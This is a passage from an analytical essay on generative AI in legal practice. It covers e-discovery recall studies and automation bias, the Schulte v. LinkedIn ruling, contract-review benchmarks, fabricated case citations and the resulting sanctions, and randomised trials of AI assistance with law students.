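The comparison depends on one team, and the researchers accept that its score of 64 per cent reflects that team and its set-up. The score is slightly better than the 59 per cent average for manual reviewers at TREC in 2009, so the team does not look unusually weak. The study does not establish that generative AI beats the best predictive coding, in which a few skilled people train the classifier. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, makes a similar point in *Gen AI TAR*, a detailed critique of the study, where he says that the tool beat one conventional workflow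 on a yes-or-no task.

### A quality check that reported 100 per cent

The human team had checked its own work in the usual way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, before the expert's sample revealed the gap. The team's sample indicated that it had found 100 per cent of the responsive material, but it had actually found 64 per cent.

Cameron explains how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer in the bottling-machine case wrongly marks the clerk's email as not responsive. The email is left out of the production, and the software, trained on that coding, gives similar emails low scores. A check that treats the reviewers' codings as correct cannot detect either error. Cameron concludes that lawyers need to test the whole process, including the human reviewers, and that a tool's own report of its performance does not meet their duty to make a reasonable check.

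Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a procedure that would have revealed the problem. Lawyers draw one random sample from the entire collection, including documents people have already rejected, and give it to qualified reviewers who don't know how anyone coded it before. With generative AI, lawyers should also repeat the test whenever they change the instructions or the supplier updates the model, since each result applies only to the version they tested.

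In the second stage of their procedure, the reviewers look again at every document where they disagreed with the original coding. This time they know what the original coding was, and they may change their minds. Redgrave's expert did something similar.

### Corrected or persuaded

The expert marked 151 documents as not responsive that the tool marked as responsive. After he finished his blind coding, the researchers showed him the tool's explanations and quotations for these documents. He then changed ten to responsive and six to borderline.

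Keeling reads this as the tool helping an expert find what he had missed. He also points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases and so was not simply deferring to the tool. Cameron sees two possibilities. If the expert's changes were correct, the answer key had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, and the expert's recall was about 88 per cent, the same as the tool's. If fluent explanations merely persuaded him, the result is more worrying. The study cannot show which happened, because no second expert reviewed the changes. It also did not test whether an explanation could lead him to reverse his decision on a document he had marked responsive.

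Cameron nevertheless says that the study showed automation bias in real conditions, which is a stronger claim than his own argument supports. People change their minds on a second reading without a machine's help. When Grossman reconsidered ten of her own contested rulings at TREC, she reversed three. The cases are not closely comparable, but they suggest that rereading alone could account for some of the ten changes in the study. The second review of the closed matter has the same gap. Its managing lawyers looked at 380 documents on which the tool and the original reviewers disagreed about the issues. They sided entirely with the tool on 167 and with the reviewers on 126, but nobody checked their decisions.

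Cameron proposes repeating the exercise in both directions, with an independent expert to check the first. The experiment would also need a group of documents that the first expert rereads without an explanation, to measure how often he changes his mind. The most direct test of automation bias would be to show him convincing explanations for labels that the independent expert had judged wrong, and count how many of those labels he accepts.

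The main comparison holds whether or not the ten changes were right. If all ten were right, the tool's recall becomes 89 per cent, while the team's can be no higher than about 69 per cent. If all ten were wrong, the original figures stand. It is still uncertain how much a lawyer adds by reviewing the tool's output alongside its explanations, as Keeling suggests. She and the tool will do better together than either alone if the explanations mostly help her correct her own mistakes. But if they mostly persuade her to accept the tool's answers, right or wrong, her approval adds little, even though she signs for the result.

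### Schulte v. LinkedIn and James v. Cerebras

Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported in January 2026 that no court had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive. Less than six months later, a judge allowed its use for that purpose, although nobody had asked her to rule on whether it was reasonable.

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California in which LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolising a market. In May 2026 LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would search its files with 25 keyword queries and let aiR make the final decision on each document found. LinkedIn would give aiR no training examples, and people would check only samples from each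 category.

Andrew Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, reports that the plaintiffs did not object to the use of aiR itself. Peck is the former judge who approved predictive coding in 2012, and he now practises at the law firm DLA Piper. The plaintiffs made three requests, and the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused all of them in an order she signed on 30 June:

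- They wanted her to stop LinkedIn from using keywords to reduce the collection before aiR saw it. She found that they had not shown anything wrong with the 25 queries, and told the two sides to discuss them within 21 days.
- They wanted LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees concerned. She pointed to the cost, since two of the employees alone had more than 800 gigabytes of data.
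- They wanted more evidence of accuracy, including elusion, error rates and the number of people checking the results. Courts in the district order this kind of inquiry into a party's search methods only when the other side shows a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs could point only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, which Beeler thought insufficient.

Beeler treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review, so the existing rules applied. Peck calls her order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. That describes the outcome correctly, but Beeler did not have to decide whether aiR was accurate. When Peck ruled on predictive coding in 2012, he had to decide whether it was good enough, and he examined studies of its accuracy. Beeler's order also binds no other court, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s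 Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes. In 2024 a court in the same district had required disclosure of recall in litigation against Uber, though it set no minimum.

Her third refusal looks harder to defend given the Redgrave study. A party that receives documents cannot easily show what is missing, and the party that holds the missing documents may honestly believe it has found everything, as the study's reviewers did. The best argument for the refusal is that courts don't usually make a party prove the accuracy of its human reviewers either, and the reviewers in the Redgrave study missed more than the software did.

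Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure in advance. The two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* did so in a discovery protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of review with its own terms. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes it as the first such protocol its author had seen. Because the parties agreed to the protocol, it is not evidence of what a court would impose on a party that refused.

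LinkedIn's plan meets the test for reliance, because the tool's label decides whether the plaintiffs receive a document, and people read only samples. Other companies were probably doing the same by then. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (March 2026) described generative AI as in regular use for reviewing and producing documents. As with predictive coding, the output of generative AI still has no authority of its own.

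### Privilege calls, summaries and chronologies

All of these tests measured labels. Privilege decisions are also yes-or-no labels that a lawyer could check by sampling, but Redgrave's working paper did not cover them. They are harder because the answer often depends on facts outside the document. For example, an email from the seller that copies in a lawyer may be confidential if the lawyer works for the seller, but not if the lawyer works for the buyer. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a project with about 500,000 documents in which a lawyer spent nearly two weeks identifying which side each firm and person was on so that the model could use the information, and lawyers still had to check the results.

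Summaries and chronologies are harder still to test, because they have no answer key. A lawyer can check each entry in a model's chronology of the late delivery against its source, but a chronology with no errors could still omit the email in which a colleague warned the seller to book its ship earlier. Whether that omission matters depends on what the case is about, and two good lawyers might build different chronologies from the same file. Citations solve only part of the problem. Cameron repeats Grossman's point that a citation proves the model looked at the right document, not that it understood it. The licence that covers the labels also covers these functions, and according to Cameron, lawyers already rely on them in live cases every day.

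## Contract analysis

A reviewer in a lawsuit only has to decide whether a document matters, but a lawyer who reads a contract also has to say what a clause means for a particular client and often propose better wording. Contract work therefore includes both retrieval, which is supposed to be automated first, and judgment, which is supposed to be automated much later.

### A cap on the seller's liability

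Suppose the seller's draft contract for the bottling machine includes this sentence in clause 19, under the heading "General": "The seller's total liability under this contract shall not exceed 25 per cent of the price." On a $2 million machine, the seller would owe at most $500,000, whatever went wrong.

The buyer's lawyer first has to find the sentence that caps the seller's liability, which is under a heading that does not mention liability. She then compares it with her client's playbook, the written rules on which terms the company accepts. If the playbook requires a cap of at least the full price, the clause does not comply. Next she rates the risk. A fire caused by the machine could cost the buyer $6 million, so the cap is dangerous if the buyer is uninsured and much less so if it is insured. Finally she decides whether to rewrite the clause. She might ask for a cap of 100 per cent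 of the price and expect to settle at 50, or she might leave the cap alone because the buyer needs the machine before summer and would rather negotiate the delivery date.

Another lawyer could check the finding and the comparison using only the contract and the playbook. The risk rating depends on facts about the buyer, and the rewriting depends on those facts and on what the seller will accept. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes "contract analysis", which includes finding the relevant clauses, from "counseling", the advice on risk that experienced lawyers give to clients they know well.

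### Finding the clause

The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) contains 510 commercial contracts from public filings with the US securities regulator. Law students marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types, including "Cap on Liability", and experienced lawyers checked their work. On average, each type makes up only about 0.25 per cent of a contract.

The researchers trained classifiers on four fifths of the contracts and tested them on the rest. The software moves a window along each contract, because a whole contract is too long for the model. At each position the model receives the description of a clause type and predicts the first and last words of a matching passage, or that there is none. More than 99 per cent of the windows contain nothing relevant, so a model trained in the ordinary way learns to answer "none" every time. The researchers prevented this by giving the empty windows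 less weight. They counted a prediction as correct if the words it shared with the marked passage made up at least half of the words found in either.

At 80 per cent recall, the best model had a precision of 44 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a model from 2018. A lawyer using the best model to find liability caps would have read more wrong passages than right ones and still missed a fifth of the caps.

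The dataset's labels also had faults. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests of legal language, left the dataset out because models scored very low on it and its labels were inconsistent. For example, annotators had sometimes marked a party's short name and sometimes a whole phrase. The students had also missed clauses. In the last stage of labelling, they reviewed suggestions from a commercial contract tool and added the correct ones, so some of the labels came from software.

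A language model needs no labelled contracts. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) put each whole contract into the prompt with a question about one clause type, and told the model to quote the relevant sentences or report that there were none. On the same test contracts the best F1 was 64 per cent, partly because an answer counted as correct only if it included every word of the marked passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores imply a recall of about 70 per cent, but it wrongly reported that a clause was missing in only about 1 per cent of cases, so most of its misses were incomplete or misplaced quotations. Its more serious fault was quoting text when the contract had no such clause, which reduced its precision to about 38 per cent.

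Newer systems return the evidence for an answer separately from the answer. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with a German law firm using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. For each question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and a word-for-word quotation with its page number, and labels the answer as copied, inferred or not found. Other software then checks that the quotation appears in the document. An expert compared 41 answers with reference answers and found that all matched, though a perfect score on so small a sample is consistent with an error rate of up to about 9 per cent.

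### Comparing it with a standard

In February 2018 LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, published the results of a contest between its product and 20 experienced US-trained lawyers. Each had to spot the risky terms in five non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that senior academic lawyers wrote the answer key, and that the software scored 94 per cent in 26 seconds while the lawyers averaged 85 per cent in 92 minutes. Prism Legal explains that the percentages combine recall and precision.

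The lawyers' scores ranged from 67 to 94 per cent, so the best of them tied with the software, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018). Legal Futures says the best lawyers beat it. Neither account supports LawGeex's claim, reported in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts*, that its software had "overtaken top lawyers". LawGeex had trained the software on thousands of non-disclosure agreements, according to Feldman's *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews* (2018). The contest is evidence that a vendor's product could match an average lawyer on one short and fairly standard kind of contract.

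Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, tested language models that nobody had trained for the task. They too worked for a vendor, Onit. They used ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, each with a description of the deal and a checklist of the client's standards. Reviewers had to say whether the contract met each standard and point to the passage that settled it. The majority view of a group of senior lawyers was the answer key. These are the F1 scores:

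| | Is the standard met? | Which passage settles it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced contract reviewers | 87% | 77% |
| Junior lawyers | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 87% | 69% |
| GPT-4, 32k version | 82% | 74% |

The better model matched the professional reviewers on the checklist question. Both models were better than the junior lawyers at locating the passage but worse than the outsourced reviewers. In the example, GPT-4 would have been about as reliable as a professional reviewer at identifying the seller's cap as too low, but less reliable than the outsourced reviewer at pointing to clause 19.

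Even in this fairly mechanical comparison, the correct answers were open to dispute. Agreement within each group was lowest among the senior lawyers, who scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The juniors scored 0.77 and the outsourced reviewers 1.

Vendors have continued to run such contests, and their own products tend to win. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* ranked LegalOn first among 11 systems. According to BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*, an April 2026 study by Ivo, a rival, found that Ivo's product performed almost identically to an experienced lawyer and beat Claude for Word. Because each vendor tested its own product, neither result is good evidence about which product is better.

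### The Vals report of February 2025

The *Vals Legal AI Report* had a stronger design. Vals AI, which tests AI products, collected questions and reference answers from large law firms, and an outsourcing company hired independent lawyers of average ability to answer the same questions. The lawyers had two weeks and did not know they were in a study. A language model graded every answer against a list of required elements. The AI tools' vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication, which probably makes the tools look better than they are.

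| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Questions about a document | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 65.0% | – |
| Questions about court transcripts | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
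| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | – | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| Research in company filings | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

Redlining, or marking deletions and insertions in a contract draft, was the contract task on which lawyers were clearly ahead. The text of Vals AI's report gives Harvey 59.4 per cent instead of 65.0, but the lawyers lead either way. The test had only 20 questions, and it covered the products' general assistants rather than their redlining features. Some of the gap came from file formats, because the tools struggled to tell new words from old in a marked-up document.

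The most complex questions required several changes to one provision, such as a limitation of liability that had to meet three requirements. The tools most often just inserted the standard text. In the bottling-machine contract, this could put a new cap of 100 per cent next to the old cap of 25 per cent, leaving the parties to argue about which one applied.

The lawyers also outscored the only tool entered in the research task, which required several steps of searching through company filings. So one of the two tasks on which the tools did worst compared with lawyers involved finding information. On data extraction, the best tool led the lawyers by four points, barely more than the margin of error of about three points on each score. The tools often stopped after finding one relevant clause when the right answer had three. The next edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025,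 covered only legal research, so it has no newer redlining scores.

### Rating the risk for this client

Risk rating has the least evidence of the four steps. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test built on Japanese model contracts with an official commentary. The AI receives one clause and a description of the client's situation. It must list the risks and the points to negotiate, then revise the clause. A grader checks the answer for three to six points from the commentary. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model in October 2026, covered 48 per cent of these points.

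That score is hard to interpret without one for practising lawyers, who might also raise good points that the commentary leaves out. Opus 5.5 also did the grading. The paper's comparison between two tasks is more informative. A small model specialised in Japanese law met 83 per cent of the requirements when it wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms, but covered only 24 per cent of the points when it had to say what was wrong with a clause. The two scores measure different things, but the large gap suggests that writing contract language was much easier for the model than working out what should worry the client.

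### Rewriting it in negotiation

Results on first drafts are consistent with this. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (September 2025) reported a test of 30 drafting tasks in which lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7 per cent of the time on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3 per cent of the time, well above that average but only one task ahead of the best lawyer, who scored 70 per cent.

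RedlineBench tests how well AI models decide which parts of someone else's draft are worth changing in a contract negotiation. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, and micro1, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published it in June 2026. Experienced lawyers negotiated three software contracts over four alternating turns and wrote down what a good response had to include at each turn. Models then received the same drafts, with a playbook and a briefing for their side, and three language models graded the edits by majority vote.

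GPT-5.5 scored 50.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5 47.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash 45.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 44.4. Every model did worst on the opening turn, scoring between 18 and 30 per cent, when it had a clean draft and had to decide for itself what to change. In later turns, after the lawyers had marked the disputed points, scores were mostly between 50 and 60 per cent.

The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They passed 80 to 99 per cent of the checks where the right move was to accept a change, but only 6 to 50 per cent of those where it was to refuse. If the buyer's lawyer raised the cap to 100 per cent and the seller changed it back to 25, a model acting for the buyer would often accept the change.

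micro1 reports no scores for lawyers, so 50 per cent does not mean half as good as a lawyer. A lawyer who made a different but sensible change would lose points too. Crosby also sells contract review by lawyers and software together, so it benefits if models need lawyers. But differences in taste can't explain the low opening scores, because the opening turn is where the lawyers agreed most. In one scenario several of them, working independently, changed the limitation-of-liability clause in the same direction. Nor is missing information a full explanation, since the models had the client's instructions.

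### Due diligence and the unexpected problem

Suppose a larger company wants to buy the drinks company. The buyer's lawyers get access to a data room, an online folder with the target's contracts and records, and must report anything that could spoil the deal. Remus and Levy expected this work, called due diligence, to take longer to automate than document review in litigation, where they argued that one pattern separates the relevant documents from the rest. Due diligence includes some work of that kind, such as listing the target's obligations, but lawyers must also notice things nobody thought to look for, like a contract with a party whose involvement might break the law. The software of the time would flag such a contract only if its training data contained something similar.

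Language models have weakened that reason, because they can recognise a clause from a description. In one Vals AI question, the contract contained a "most favoured nation" clause, a promise to treat one customer at least as well as any other, without using that name. CoCounsel and the lawyers found it, but the other three tools did not.

Lawyers still decide what to look for in the system that Hübers and colleagues built. The model first sorts each document into one of 72 types, and its first choice was right for 98 per cent of the documents in one real German deal and 95 per cent in another. The type then determines which questions the model answers from a list that lawyers have written. If a company has made a supplier an unusual promise that the list does not cover, the system has no question that would find it. Lawyers also assign the risk ratings, and the model that drafts the report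 may not change them. The system therefore automates the part of due diligence that Remus and Levy thought easy, but it does not test whether the part they thought hard can be automated.

Two other tests are closer to the real task because the model must find problems without being told where they are. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), models had to find contradictions planted in contracts, and they often missed the subtle ones or explained them badly. *ContractScrub* (2026) covers the final proofreading of a contract for errors such as misused defined terms and wrong cross-references. Only one leading model found more than 60 per cent of the errors on average. Both tests are still easier than the real task in one respect, because the model is told what kind of fault to expect.

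The forecast has therefore held up better than the reasoning behind it. By mid-2026 a party to a lawsuit could let a language model make the final decision on which documents to hand over, while the German system still passed every finding to a lawyer. But one system is weak evidence about a whole industry, and none of these tests compares lawyers with current models on a complete data room.

### Approving contracts unread

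There is little public evidence that companies let software approve contracts nobody has read. Crosby is a good place to look, because it sells quick reviews to sales teams that want to close deals. CodeX TechIndex's *Crosby* describes a service in which software agents and lawyers review, mark up and negotiate contracts together. According to Sacra's analyst profile, *Slack-native Contract Review for Sales*, a lawyer signs off on every review.

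A lawyer's signature on a contract review doesn't show how much of the contract she read. If she checks only the clauses the software flagged, she is relying on it for the rest and will miss any problem it missed there. Contract review may therefore have partly crossed the threshold at which lawyers rely on software without checking its work, even in services that keep a human in the loop, and an outsider could not tell.

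Hendrycks and colleagues point out that small companies and individuals often sign contracts without reading them because lawyers cost too much. A tool that misses a fifth of the dangerous clauses would still help them, so they have reason to rely on software that a large company's lawyers would reject.

### The order of the four steps

The evidence does not show that software learned to find clauses before it learned to compare them with a standard. In the January 2024 study, GPT-4 was better than the junior lawyers at locating the relevant passage and roughly matched them at the comparison. It matched the outsourced reviewers at the comparison but was worse at locating the passage. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since finding a clause usually means matching a marked passage, while comparing it with a standard requires only a yes or no. But the scoring can't explain why leading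 models in 2026 missed so many cross-reference errors, which a patient clerk could find.

Rewriting a contract involves tasks that belong at different points in the order. Tools could match lawyers at writing a first draft by September 2025, before there was any good evidence that they could rate a client's risks. In 2026 they were still bad at choosing which clauses to contest, a choice that depends on the risk rating.

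Contract analysis partly supports the retrieval-first claim, because advice on risk and negotiation did come after the simpler steps. But in RedlineBench, the models scored lowest on the opening moves, where the lawyers agreed most. This is evidence against the usual explanation that judgment comes last because competent people disagree about the answers. The models had the most trouble when nobody had told them which clause to look at, and that difficulty affects searching as much as judgment.

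## Legal research and drafting

A lawyer has to find the relevant law before she can write a memo, but language models could write convincing memos before they could search the law dependably. By 2023 GPT-4 could write a fluent memo on almost any legal question, though some of the cases it cited did not exist. This order contradicts the prediction that retrieval would be automated before drafting.

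*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) dates the first legal databases to about fifty years ago, and a defender of the retrieval-first claim can cite this history. But those databases relied on keyword search, so lawyers still had to think of the query and read the results. In the bottling-machine dispute, for example, the buyer's lawyer wants a decision in which a strike did not excuse a seller who had booked its ship too late. A keyword search can't use that description as a query.

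### How a language model invents a case

Suppose the buyer's lawyer asks a chatbot for a memo on the strike. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its training text includes many legal documents, so it has learned how a memo is usually organized, from stating the rule to dealing with difficult precedent. It has also learned that a citation has two party names, a volume number, a page number and a year.

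The model, however, has no list of cases to consult. It usually gets the details of a famous decision right because the decision appears thousands of times in its training text. A minor decision about late freight may appear once or never, so the model fills each part of the citation with something typical, and the result looks like a real one. The memo can still be persuasive, because persuasion depends on structure and phrasing that thousands of documents share, while a citation is correct only if it matches one particular document.

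Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant text before the model writes. Software divides a library of cases into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the lawyer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then cite a real case from those passages, and the lawyer can open the source to check.

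Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) prevents many fabrications but leaves other errors. The search may return a decision from the wrong state, or one that a higher court later overruled. The model may cite a real case for something the court never held. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in leading legal research tools with RAG. The tools have changed since, so those rates describe an early stage of the technology.

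Reasoning models address a different weakness by working through intermediate steps before they answer. A model can list what the seller must prove, test each point against the facts and identify when a case it was going to cite favours the other side. Without a search tool, though, it can only check a citation against the same faulty memory that produced it.

Most current products combine search with reasoning. When Vals AI tested legal research separately in October 2025, all the AI products, including ChatGPT, scored higher than the lawyers. A month earlier, the best tool had narrowly beaten the best lawyer in the drafting benchmark. By these measures, AI caught up with lawyers in research and drafting at almost the same time, although its writing had been good enough for people to trust years earlier.

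### The record in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Manhattan judge Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. The figure comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

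The count stood at about 712 in late December 2025, and about 90 per cent of those decisions dated from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore added roughly twice as many decisions in the first ten and a half months of 2026 as courts had issued in all of 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate tracker in Britain reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

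These numbers don't give an error rate. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated content, including a few where someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. He misses every invented case that no opponent or judge noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, and the count could rise even while the tools improve, because more people use them. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96 per cent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

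Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Lawyers have more to lose, because a court can fine them or report them to the body that licenses them. These are some of the penalties:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case over a lawyer's false citations. He then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
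- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, as Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

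Experience does not always prevent mistakes with AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Some judges have also relied on cases that do not exist.

Software can catch this kind of error by looking up each citation in court records. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that do so. Charlotin is testing his own tool, but he told AFP that he could not guarantee it would not make mistakes (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

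Checking that the cited cases are genuine does not catch the harder errors. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas points out that every case in a brief can be genuine while the brief overstates one holding and omits the decision that hurts the client. Finding those errors requires knowing what the brief should have argued.

The sanctions fall on lawyers who skipped the check, and they do not show how often others caught the same errors before filing.

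### Sixty students and GPT-4

Courts mostly see AI drafts that went wrong, so evidence about the rest has to come from experiments. Choi and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis in the summer of 2023. They gave sixty law students at the University of Minnesota several hours of training with GPT-4 and set them four tasks that junior lawyers often do. Each student was randomly assigned to do some tasks with GPT-4 and some without. The researchers graded the work without knowing which tasks had been done with GPT-4.

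| Task | Change in grade (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 made the students faster but barely improved the quality of their work. Even on the contract, the gain was smaller than the difference between a B and a B+. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students improved most. It saved fast and slow workers about the same amount of time.

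AI also helped most with documents that usually follow a template, and it did not improve the quality of the client memo, which depends most on analysis. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with law school exams, GPT-4 improved students' answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*). From these results, a forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that AI would take over routine drafting first and leave legal analysis to people for some time.

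### Newer tools, six tasks

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the next trial, held in October 2024. The trial compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which had no legal library, with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses RAG. The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, wrote an email to a client, a memo to a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate (a request that a court handle related cases together), a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

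*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, states that law professors would mark each piece of work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and that the average would be its quality score. Students reported their own working time. The researchers registered this plan more than six weeks after the experiment ended, so the registration protects less than usual against choosing measures to suit the results.

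LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the main results of the working paper:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 10 to 28% | 8 to 15% |
| Saving in time, on five of the six | 12 to 28% | 14 to 37% |
| Gain in productivity | 34 to 140% | 38 to 115% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 11 | 3 |

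The published version of the paper gives productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent, but these are the least useful of its results, and the quality and time figures are easier to interpret. The researchers defined productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, but a score of 6 on a 1-to-7 scale is not twice as good as a 3. The gains also look too large given the quality and time results. If one task had combined o1-preview's biggest quality gain with its biggest saving in time, productivity would have risen by about 78 per cent (1.28 divided by 0.72), far below the top of the reported range. This is probably because the researchers computed the ratio for each student before averaging, so a few students who finished very quickly raised the average a lot.

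Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students using o1-preview also produced better legal analysis on three of the six tasks, whereas GPT-4 had not improved legal analysis in 2023. Results on accuracy were mixed. The only clear gain came with o1-preview on a task about a single document that the students already had. That task required no research, so the model's lack of access to legal sources was not a disadvantage.

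Students using Vincent AI produced no more hallucinations than students working without AI, so in this setting search had removed the extra risk of hallucination from using AI. The reasoning model produced deeper analysis but also more hallucinations. Search and analysis, which the retrieval-first claim puts at opposite ends of the sequence, were improving at the same time in separate products, and vendors were already combining them.

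The pattern across tasks had changed since the 2023 trial, in which the contract gained most and the analytical memo least. This time neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the set and the most standardised document. Productivity gains were especially strong on the persuasive letter and the analysis of the complaint.

The simplest reading is that a better model extended the help from templates to argument in little more than a year. A forecast based on the 2023 results would have given very little warning of this change. This reading is tentative, because the two trials used different tasks and, according to the registry entry, any comparison with the 2023 results would be exploratory. Students may also write a standard agreement well without help, which leaves little room for improvement.

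### Reasoning after the AI is gone

Courts and bar rules depend on lawyers checking what a model writes. This safeguard fails if lawyers who use AI lose the ability to check it. In Thomson Reuters' *Law Student Pulse Survey 2026* (2026), conducted in the spring, 74 per cent of more than 1,800 law students said that relying too much on AI could harm their skills. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, now ban AI for most coursework.

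Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, all at Minnesota, tested the fear directly in a trial that they published in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About a hundred senior law students did four tasks in a row on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. Midwest Frontier AI, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes the tasks:

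1. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to new facts in a second memo, again without AI. They could consult their own first memo.
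4. Everyone revised the second memo with Gemini in 20 minutes.

The researchers registered in advance a prediction that the students who had used Gemini at the start would do worse in the third task, because they would have read the sources less carefully. The prediction was wrong. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the first memos were 50 to 70 per cent better with AI, and the average student ranked at the 71st percentile for quality with it and the 25th without it. The two groups did equally well on the multiple-choice test, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers, and the students who had used AI earlier did better on the application memo.

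In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that AI gave the students a better understanding of the rules, which they carried into the later task. His evidence is that their advantage on that task disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first memo. But the students still had that memo in front of them when they wrote the second, so the advantage would also disappear if they had simply been working from better notes. The two groups showed no difference in understanding on the closed-book test. I find the better-notes explanation at least as likely. Either way, early use of AI did no measurable harm over three hours.

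A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the material, so the trial had compared AI with hurried reading. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that students without AI had used about 69 minutes on average. The commenter noted that this figure covers both reading and writing, and the researcher conceded that they could not separate the two. Lawyers also work to deadlines, so the objection limits how widely the result applies but doesn't refute it.

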